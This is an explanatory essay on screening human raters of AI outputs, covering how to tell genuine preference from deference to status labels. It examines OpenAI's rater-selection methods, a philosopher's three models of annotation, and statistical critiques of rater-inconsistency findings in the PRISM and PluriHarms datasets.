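# Screening human raters of AI outputs for genuine preference and deference to status

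## What it means for a rater to defer

Companies that build AI models, and organisations that rank them, ask people to judge what the models write. These people are called raters, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labelers. Some are contractors who work through long queues of examples for pay, and others are members of the public who vote on a website. The people who collect the ratings want to learn about the outputs, but a rater can click on an answer because it is better or because an impressive name appears beside it, and the click alone doesn't show which. Screening raters means trying to tell these two reasons apart.

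### Comparisons, scores and what they are for

The most common rating task is the paired comparison. The rater reads a prompt (the question or instruction that a user gave the model) and two answers to it, then marks the better one. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit because of a worn carpet. The rater must choose between Answer A, which is long and cites a statute, and Answer B, which is short and tells the tenant which receipts to ask for.

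Alternatively, the rater sees a single answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 5. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert writes that comparisons are the usual training data, with scores often kept as extra information. In practice, comparisons can also use a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. Developers who used the eight-point scale reduced each rating to A or B before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer can be better than the other without being good.

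One of the two main uses of ratings is ranking models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the company turns their votes into a leaderboard. Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), a model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

The other use is training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard sequence. Developers first tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect paired comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards, with a penalty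 for moving too far from the tuned model.

Ranking and training commonly rest on the same piece of mathematics, the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every answer a hidden score r and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Each score belongs to an AI model on a leaderboard, and to a particular answer to a particular prompt in RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on reasoning models, describes adapting an existing language model to output a single number and fitting that number to human choices with this formula.

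The formula has no term for what else was on the rater's screen. If a name or a vote count influenced the choice, the fitted scores include that influence as if it were quality.

### What would change the judgement

Suppose a rater compares two answers and picks A, which has the word "expert" beside it. Later the rater sees the same two answers, unchanged, with the word beside B, and picks B.

From here on, a genuine preference means a rater's judgement about the output itself. It would change if somebody rewrote the output, but it would stay the same on a second viewing, or if the word "expert" were removed or moved to the other answer. Status deference is choosing or scoring an output because of its supposed author or endorser, or because of what the rater thinks somebody expects. A deferential judgement changes when the status label (the information beside an output that signals rank or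 source) is moved, even though the text stays the same.

This definition is counterfactual and doesn't depend on whether the rater is sincere. The rater in the example may honestly find the statute in A persuasive when A is labelled "expert", and honestly find B refreshingly practical a day later. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat wider set of criteria for a genuine preference. It stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person actually chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes. The paper also describes raters who have no opinion but answer anyway (a non-attitude) and raters who form one on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent (a constructed preference). A status label is about as prominent as anything on the page, so it could shape a constructed preference.

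Deference comes in degrees, as the Bradley-Terry formula illustrates. Suppose an "expert" label adds a fixed amount d to the score of the answer that carries it. In an invented example, the rater scores B half a point above A without the label, and d is one point. The rater then picks A 38% of the time with no label, 62% with "expert" on A, and 18% with "expert" on B. The majority choice flips with the label because d is larger than the gap between the answers. If B were three points better, the same rater would pick it nearly every time, even with "expert" on A. So a flip on one pair reflects both how close the answers were and how deferential the rater is.

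The effect of combining many such ratings in one dataset depends on which answers carried the label. If each answer carried it half the time, the rater picks A in 40% of cases on average, close to the unlabelled 38%. If A always carried it, the average is 62%, and recruiting more raters only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the general point about a different influence, the strain under which raters work. Influences that scatter around a stable judgement tend to average out, while influences that push most raters the same way do not. The paper presents a hypothesis without measurements, but the algebra does not depend on the cause. A reward model trained on ratings pushed in one direction typically receives only the prompt and the answers, so the extra reward goes to whatever in the text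 accompanied the label, perhaps A's length or its references to statutes.

### Where deference comes from

The word "expert" marks a source as prestigious. Psychologists have long studied the effect of prestigious sources. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif put the names of well-known authors under short passages of prose and asked students to rank the passages.

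A rater can also defer to the person running the study or paying for the work. Even without the word "expert", a rater might pick A, the long answer, because the client's emails keep praising thorough answers. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the name "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey to participants what an experiment is meant to show, including rumours about the study and the procedure itself. He argued that participants want to be a "good subject" and help the study succeed, and he thought they respond to such cues largely without being conscious of it. Orne was writing about student volunteers, but a contractor who depends on the client for the next batch of work has at least as much reason to guess what the client wants.

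A rater who applies a client's written standard, such as marking down any answer without a source, is still judging the text, because removing the source from answer A would change the judgement and moving a label would not. A rater defers when they instead guess which verdict the client wants and give it.

A rater may also defer to other raters. The screen might show that 42 of 50 people chose A, or a colleague might say so, as in Solomon Asch's experiments, where people judged the length of lines after hearing others give a unanimous wrong answer. When a rater's judgement shifts towards other people's, this is called conformity. Finally, the interface itself may suggest an answer, with a box already ticked or a recommendation from another AI model that the rater only has to confirm. Such a suggestion can influence the rater even if it doesn't come from a person.

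### When deferring is a mistake

A rater can defer for two different reasons, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", meaning expectations that bring good feeling when one meets them and estrangement when one doesn't. Two raters may both click on the expert's answer, one because experts probably know tenancy law and the other because contradicting an expert would look foolish.

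Deutsch and Gerard note that normative and informational influence usually occur together but can occur separately. People say things they disbelieve in order to fit in, and they also accept an opponent's claim as evidence without wanting to agree with him. Anonymity can help screeners distinguish the two. It should weaken normative influence, because nobody can trace a judgement back to the person who made it, but it doesn't make an expert any less knowledgeable. Deutsch and Gerard also imagine someone who compares two lines by eye and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives the opposite result. That person may well change their mind, but it would be odd to say they did so to win the instrument's approval. A suggested answer on a rater's screen can influence the rater in much the same way.

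*Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes private acceptance, a real change of opinion, as the normal result of informational influence. Asking raters whether they believe their ratings will therefore not expose this influence.

Deference is sometimes reasonable, and screening need not always expose it. Suppose exactly one of two answers states the law correctly, and the client wants to know which. From reading alone, the rater puts 60% on B. The rater also knows that when one of two such answers is labelled "expert", that answer is right nine times in ten, regardless of the rater's own impression. With the label on A, the odds in favour of A are (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1), or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. With the label on B, the probability that B is right rises to about 93%. A rater who wants to be correct will therefore pick whichever answer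 carries the label, which is the behaviour that looked damning above. When the label is on A, the rater should still pick B only if expert-labelled answers are right less than 60% of the time.

That rater is still deferring by the definition given earlier. Whether deferring is an error depends on how informative the label is and what the rating is for. If the label is false or irrelevant to the question, following it makes the answer worse or no better. An expert has little relevant knowledge about some questions, such as which of two poems this rater enjoys more. A rater who defers to win approval bases the choice on no evidence about the text, so it can be right only by luck or because the person they want to please happens to be right.

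Even well-founded deference is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the outputs. If a hundred raters follow the word "expert" on the screen, their ratings repeat what the client who put it there already knew, but in the dataset they look like a hundred independent opinions. The same applies to visible votes. Deutsch and Gerard allow that three uncertain judges who agree may be better evidence than one, but only if each has looked for themselves.

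### Five checks

People who collect ratings have five main ways to look for trouble. They differ in what they keep constant.

| Check | What the checker does | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Gives a rater and an expert the same items and counts how often they answer alike (the agreement rate) | The items | The person judging |
| Golden questions | Mixes items with a predetermined answer into the ordinary work | The item and its correct answer | The rater |
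| Repeated items | Shows a rater the same item again later and counts how often the answer is the same (test-retest consistency) | The rater, the item and the screen | The occasion |
| Blind condition | Shows the outputs with no information about their source, for comparison with ratings that had it | The outputs | Whether a label is present |
| Swapped labels | Moves a label to the wrong output on purpose | The outputs and the presence of a label | Which output carries it |

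The rater in the example can score perfectly on the first three checks. If the "expert" label usually marks the answer that real experts prefer, a rater who follows the label will agree closely with experts. Golden questions have the same gap whenever the label is visible and correct. They also need items with a clear right answer, where a rater has the least reason to defer. Repeated items show the same label with the same text, so the rater picks A twice and appears perfectly consistent. Repetition is good at finding people who answer at random, but, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, it misses raters who consistently apply the wrong standard, such as reading "helpful" as "informative".

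In the blind condition, the rater chooses without seeing the label, and that choice is the nearest thing to the rater's own view. Arena's *FAQ* describes a blind vote in which the two models' names appear only afterwards, and votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking. Hiding the names prevents one kind of deference, but measuring it also requires ratings of the same outputs with the names shown. Blinding can also fail, because a rater may recognise a model by its style.

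Tests that swap labels come closest to the definition of deference, because they change only the label, which ought to make no difference to a judgement of the text. The label effect is the change in ratings or choices that the label alone causes. It doesn't reveal the motive, because a rater who trusts experts and a rater who fears looking foolish both follow the label when it moves to another text.

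Showing one person both versions can also reveal what the experimenter expects. Orne remarked that when participants take the same test twice with something in between, even the dullest realises that the experimenter expects a change. He also suspected that people who see an expectation too plainly try too hard to resist it. A rater who notices the "expert" label moving between answers may start marking experts down. Sherif avoided this in one of his experiments by preparing two forms with the same passages and the names in a different order, and giving each form to half the students. That design measures how much a name changes people's judgments on average, but it cannot identify whose judgments changed, because each student saw only one arrangement. Screening an individual takes many different pairs, with the label sometimes on the answer that other raters prefer when they see no labels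 and sometimes on the other answer.

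## How OpenAI chose raters by their agreement with researchers

Three OpenAI papers, from 2019, 2020 and 2022, report how often raters agreed with researchers and how the researchers responded. The researchers who served as the experts had also ordered the ratings, so a rater could score well either by sharing their preferences or by working out what they were.

### Low agreement in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on people's choices among four texts. In one task, raters saw a book excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. In another, they picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the raters. The researchers explained the work with written instructions and about 100 comparisons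 they had answered themselves.

Two researchers who answered the same question picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random clicking. According to the main text of the paper, researchers and raters agreed only 38% of the time on the happy continuations and 46% on the Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix gives those two figures for pairs of raters instead, and lists researcher-rater agreement as 44% and 38%, each give or take 5 points. One version must be a mistake, but in both, raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other.

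After training on 60,000 choices, the model mostly summarised posts by copying whole sentences from them, and 96% of the time raters preferred these summaries to the ones people had written for their own posts. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had been judging quality by a different standard from the one the researchers intended. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a rater who just looks for copying can work quickly.

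Those raters probably weren't deferring to anybody, since their choices depended on the text. But their judgements were poor, and a rater who tried to guess what the researchers wanted might have been more useful. Scale screened its freelancers with golden questions, but it took the reference answers mainly from raters it already trusted, so freelancers who used the same shortcuts as those raters could pass.

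### Training raters to agree

A year later, an overlapping team worked on Reddit summaries again. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined their goal as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they didn't have time to do all the comparisons themselves.

The researchers first compared many summaries, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters and wrote instructions. New raters then went through paid training. On some practice comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Once the main work began, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and researchers sometimes held video calls with individual raters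 to discuss disagreements. The team fired the lowest performers.

Raters now chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%. They agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points), so the gap could easily be noise. The 77% covers only comparisons between summaries from a single model, a subset the team chose because researchers had answered more of those comparisons. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time. The rate ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

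### Correcting for chance

It isn't obvious how 60% on four-way choices compares with 73% on two-way choices. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the agreement rate expected if both people answered independently but still chose each option as often as they really do. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

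On two-way choices where each option wins half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement rate of 77% then gives (0.77 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54. On four-way choices where each option wins a quarter of the time, p_e is 0.25, and an agreement rate of 60% gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, about 0.47. The table uses the same assumption of balanced answers for the other figures.

| Who is compared | Agreement rate | Expected by chance | Kappa |
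|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, 2019 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Researcher and rater, 2019 (main text) | 38% to 46% | 25% | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Two researchers, 2020 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Researcher and rater, 2020, subset | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Researcher and rater, 2020, whole training set | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

After the correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both studies, but raters' agreement with researchers rose from 0.28 at best to 0.46 or more. Some of that gain may come from Stiennon and colleagues leaving out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which were presumably the hard ones. Still, a gain of that size suggests that the training and selection led raters to answer more like the researchers.

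### The InstructGPT screening test

The third paper turned selection into a formal test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that the company trained to do what users ask. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and covered far more than summaries, including some sensitive subjects. The team hired about 40 contractors, through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, after putting candidates through four steps:

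1. Candidates flagged sensitive material, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers had labelled the same items and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several model outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
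3. Candidates wrote their own answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The team wanted broad coverage but could not legally hire by demographic group.

The first three steps measured candidates against what the researchers thought, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. The fourth step relied on the candidate's own word and had no objective score, so the researchers made the final choice by judgement, working from anonymised results.

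How strict a 75% agreement cutoff is depends on the task. On balanced two-way comparisons, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.50, roughly the level that the researchers of 2019 and 2020 reached with each other. On flagging, it depends on how many of the items are sensitive. If a quarter are, a candidate who never flags anything agrees with the researchers on the other three quarters and meets the cutoff with a kappa of 0. The writing test would probably screen out such a candidate.

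The raters who passed the screening test and produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the test, to see whether other people would like the model too. This group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. If both groups faced equally hard items, the test did not increase agreement among raters. That is not necessarily a flaw, because the researchers were selecting for agreement with themselves and for care with sensitive material. Raters can also agree on something the researchers dislike, as in 2019, when raters preferred copied sentences.

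The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. So the main result didn't depend on the screening, at least for a difference between models that large. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that dropping the raters with the poorest agreement from their training data did not improve the reward model.

### Sharing a taste and guessing it

Two candidates take a screening test that includes the question about the tenant's worn carpet, and the researchers prefer Answer A, the long one that cites a statute. The first candidate picks A because he thinks a tenant needs the law. The second would rather have the short answer about receipts, but picks A because he noticed in training that the researchers always praise thoroughness when they explain their choices. If both continue this way, they will finish with the same agreement rate and the same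 kappa. By the definition used here, the first has a genuine preference and the second is deferring, but the researchers can't tell them apart by their scores.

The test may even favour the second candidate. In a simple model, each comparison has one answer that the research team as a whole would settle on, and each researcher gives that answer with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both give the team's answer or both miss it, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals the 73% agreement of 2020 when a is about 0.84. A rater who always gives the team's answer would then agree with any single researcher 84% of the time. A rater who judges exactly as well as a researcher, with their own quirks and slips, would agree only 73% of the time and on average fall below a 75% cutoff.

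The exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, because real comparisons vary in difficulty and InstructGPT used different items. Even so, a rater who always gave the answer most of the team favored would agree with the researchers at least as often as an ordinary team member does. On the same assumptions, the raters' 77% agreement means they gave the team's answer about 90% of the time. They could have done so by reading carefully with the right criteria or by paying close attention to what the researchers preferred.

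The researchers' agreement with each other is just as ambiguous. It ran from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and Stiennon and colleagues report that it reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. The summaries presumably hadn't changed, so the discussion must have changed somebody's rating. One researcher may have pointed out that a summary left out the main question in the post, and the others looked again and saw that it did. That would be a better judgement of the text, and Deutsch and Gerard would call it informational influence. Or a junior researcher may have given way to a senior one, which they would call normative influence. The 95% figure fits either explanation. After such a discussion, the ratings are also no longer independent.

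Raters had the same kind of discussions, in the chat room and on the video calls, with people who could fire them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the source of the instructions shaped the raters' preferences. The last two would count as what Orne called demand characteristics.

A better test would measure agreement before candidates see any of the researchers' choices, and again afterwards. The first candidate above should score well both times, and the second should improve sharply, though that improvement would be hard to interpret because good training also changes what people notice. A cleaner test would tell trained raters that a different client, with unknown tastes, had ordered the next batch. Raters who had been guessing what the researchers preferred would have no basis for guessing what the new client preferred.

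### Whether the researchers wanted deference

The test fails to catch raters who guess what the researchers want. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne argues that whether such guessing is a fault depends on the raters' role. He distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the model's designers, who lack the time to judge every output. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a rating they think is wrong. It therefore makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers and drop those who don't, and the second candidate is good at the job. If the designers change their minds, they will want the ratings to change too. The InstructGPT team did something like this when it told raters to prioritize helpfulness while producing training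 data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

When ratings serve as evidence, they tell the designers something they didn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether a phrase would offend its members. Raters on factual questions need to know the subject, and raters who report a community's views should either resemble that community or understand it well. In both cases, if raters guess what the designers think, the designers get their own opinion back and may mistake it for confirmation.

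An agreement test can favor deference over accuracy, as an invented example shows. Candidates must pick the correct one of two answers about medication, and the researchers' own answers are right 80% of the time. A nurse who works independently and is right 90% of the time agrees with the researchers on 74% of the items: 72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong. Another candidate knows no pharmacology but gives the same answer as the researchers 90% of the time by predicting what they will choose, whether or not that answer is right. This candidate is right on only 74% of the items. If the researchers required more than 75% agreement, they would reject the nurse and hire the second candidate.

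Under authority, raters have a say because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They are a random or representative group of the public, and their decisions bind the developer if the developer has agreed to this. Their answers count even when the developer disagrees, and nobody should expect them to agree with one another. Screening out raters who differ from the designers would be like expelling legislators for voting against the government. Coyne therefore calls combining authority and extension inconsistent.

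Coyne thinks mixtures of extension and evidence usually fail too, because raters can't aim at two standards at once. He allows an exception when designers want only that the model be correct, because extending their wishes then means finding the truth. This is the natural defence of a test like OpenAI's, since the researchers were presumably trying to get their own labels right. But Coyne concludes that such designers should select raters for their ability to find the truth, and agreement with the researchers measures that ability only to the extent that the researchers are right.

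He places all three OpenAI papers under extension. The evidence is plain for the last of them, in which Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". His contrasting example is Anthropic's work from the same year, in which Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement.

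InstructGPT doesn't fit the category perfectly. Coyne notes that asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they can identify treats them as sources of knowledge that the researchers lack. He also thinks an instruction to check whether outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. He doesn't mention that, for borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to ask which output they would rather receive themselves from a customer assistant. So raters chosen for sharing the team's judgements were told to rely on their own preferences in the hardest cases.

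Deference under extension is harmless as long as everyone knows whose preferences the data contain. It becomes a problem when a developer selects raters for agreement with its staff and then presents the data as what people prefer. Coyne calls this misattribution and points out that it can make responsibility for a harmful output seem to shift from the designers to the raters.

### What developers disclose now

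Few outsiders can check for misattribution, because developers publish little about how they choose raters. For *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents ranged from the InstructGPT paper, which he lists as the documentation for GPT-3.5, to the August 2025 documentation for GPT-5. Among other things, he looked for descriptions of how each developer hired, selected and prepared its raters, including any pilots, screening and training.

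Developers mostly disclosed the form of the task, such as whether raters compared answers or edited them, but gave limited detail on how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis found less detail in the recent documents, and worries that failing to report how human feedback is collected hides the people who do the work. This may be partly because developers now rely more on feedback from AI models, which he also describes. His single-author working paper covers what companies have written down, so a company may screen raters carefully without reporting it.

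His survey stops in September 2025, so it doesn't show what developers released after that. In April 2026, Coyne still found the reasons for such design choices "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated" in technical reports. He had to rely on the InstructGPT paper, by then four years old, for an account of how OpenAI selected raters.

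## Repeated questions in the PRISM and PluriHarms data

Repeating a question allows a rater's answer to be compared with their own earlier one, without anyone knowing which is right, whereas OpenAI's screening test compared candidates with researchers. Ghafouri and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for repeated questions. They found raters who contradicted themselves, sometimes by almost the full length of the scale, and concluded that much of the data used for RLHF may not record preferences at all. The contradictions are real, but several of the paper's percentages are weaker evidence than they appear.

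### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories, two of which come from older research. One of these, the non-attitude, goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question months apart were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion to report. Later survey researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that results shift sharply when a survey offers an "I don't know" option, which rating tasks often lack.

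The idea of constructed preferences comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often form preferences while answering a question. For example, someone may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

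A measurement artifact is a rating that reflects a fault in the task or its execution, such as a rater who misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. The remaining ratings reflect genuine preferences, which may still be weak or unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to discard or downweight non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences, repair tasks that cause artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

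To tell the categories apart, they propose four diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | What the rater judges more than once | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at different times | Non-attitude |
| Framing | The same request in different words | Constructed preference |
| Order | The same two answers in the opposite order | Careless or hurried clicking |
| Cross-item | Different items that involve the same value | No coherent position on that value |

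For the temporal, framing and order diagnostics, a rater's score is the share of repeats on which they give the same answer. On a 100-point scale, answers within some tolerance, such as 15 points, count as the same. The cross-item score is a correlation between the rater's answers to related items.

### Looking for repeats in existing data

Neither dataset was designed to test raters twice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, most of whom talked with AI models about subjects they chose themselves. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each turn.

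In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children). The dataset contains no AI answers. They chose many borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to convert each prompt in both datasets into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then collected pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, using a stricter similarity threshold for PRISM (0.9) than for PluriHarms (0.7). They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

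Fifteen points is a low threshold for calling two scores contradictory. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores, and they regard a larger gap as more than ordinary noise. But if the shifts follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation. If a PRISM rater's opinion stays the same but each slider placement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, two scores for the same answer will differ by 15 points or more about 20% of the time. Random error of that size can't explain a jump from 10 to 100, but it could account for many of the smaller gaps.

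Many pairs also weren't repeats. The prompts matched exactly in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but only 65 of those 135 also had matching answers. The other 70 had different answers to the same prompt, and one answer may have been better.

In PluriHarms, all 673 ratings come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, for instance because it sought the trust of younger children. Raters scored that prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The paper classes these ratings as consistent in its detailed analysis of the seven pairs, but they appear to make up over 40% of the 240 "inconsistencies" in the headline count.

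The three equivalent pairs give better evidence. On these, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, two prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater gave 100 to the version about "boron control systems" and 0 to the version about "boron levels". The wording also affected the group's average rating, which was 80 for one version and 65 for the other. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone could reasonably argue that "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", but it is hard to justify a 100-point gap on those grounds.

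### How 20% became 56.4%

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. This can be consistent with the overall rate of 19.9%, because the overall rate gives more weight to raters with many pairs, while the median counts each rater once. For example, if nine raters each have two pairs and contradict themselves on one, and a tenth has 72 pairs and contradicts himself on nine, the ten raters are inconsistent on 18 of 90 pairs, or 20%, but the median rater's rate is 50%.

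In PRISM, though, the two figures probably describe different sets of pairs. The paper gives 23.7 points as the average gap across all the candidate pairs. If there were 683 pairs and 547 differed by less than 15 points, the remaining 136 would have to differ by almost 59 points on average to bring the overall average to 23.7. The 44 of these that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differ by an average of 35.

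An appendix to the paper describes a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, found with the same similarity threshold, in which 54.9% of pairs differ by 15 points or more. A median of 56.4% would fit this set easily. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) counts 30,049 answers to opening prompts in 8,011 PRISM conversations. Pairing the answers within each conversation gives between 42,000 and 44,100 pairs, so the larger set seems to consist mostly of different models' answers to the same prompt.

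Raters were supposed to score those answers differently. Chen and colleagues found that the best and worst scores within a conversation were typically 52 points apart. If the inference about the larger set is right, the 56.4% mostly measures how often people distinguished between answers and is not evidence that the typical rater is unreliable.

The PluriHarms median of 36.7% probably has a similar origin. It equals 11 out of 30, and each of the 100 raters has 30 pairs only if the similarity threshold drops to 0.60, which includes pairs of even less similar prompts.

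### What the 44 identical repeats can carry

The strictest comparison in the paper uses only PRISM pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. In 44 of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues coded each of the 44 for the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anybody could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then used these codes to assign each pair to a category.

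| Category | Pairs | An example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a friendly offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The model repeated the prompt word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

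It's hard to imagine a view about greetings that would produce scores of 10, 50 and 100. But scores alone often can't separate the categories, so the categorization depends on how the coders saw the content. One participant gave 100 and 50 to identical polite replies to a thank-you message, and Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude. Two identical answers giving cookbook advice to somebody who had asked for a story also got 100 and 50. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because a reader could see the advice either as helpful or as a failure to follow instructions.

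They report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, and treat this pattern as support for the categories. The finding is partly circular, because generic content was one of the signs they used to identify non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

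These pairs also may not test stability over time. In PRISM, every turn after the first showed two answers from the same model, and a model can produce the same short greeting twice. Some of the 44 pairs may therefore be identical answers that a rater saw together. Scoring one at 100 and the other at 50 would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that the rater's opinion changed between occasions. The rater might have felt obliged to pick a winner, or might have scored only one of the answers. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which would make sense if the sliders started in the middle and some people left them there.

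Finally, Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the pairs with large gaps, so nobody can turn the 44 into a rate without knowing how many identical repeats received similar scores. The 44 show that some people give very different scores to identical text, but not that 57% of inconsistency in such data, let alone 57% of ratings, comes from people without opinions.

### Consistent raters and harsh raters

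In PluriHarms, raters with below-average inconsistency gave prompts harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other raters did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so treating all raters alike makes the combined judgement more permissive too.

The measure of inconsistency here involves no repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much a person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect if they had picked the same number of that person's ratings at random:

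inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random group

A low ratio means that a rater gives similar scores to different prompts about the same subject. The rater may be applying a firm principle, or may not have noticed that some requests about child harm are much worse than others. A rater who carefully distinguishes between such requests gets a higher ratio and looks less consistent.

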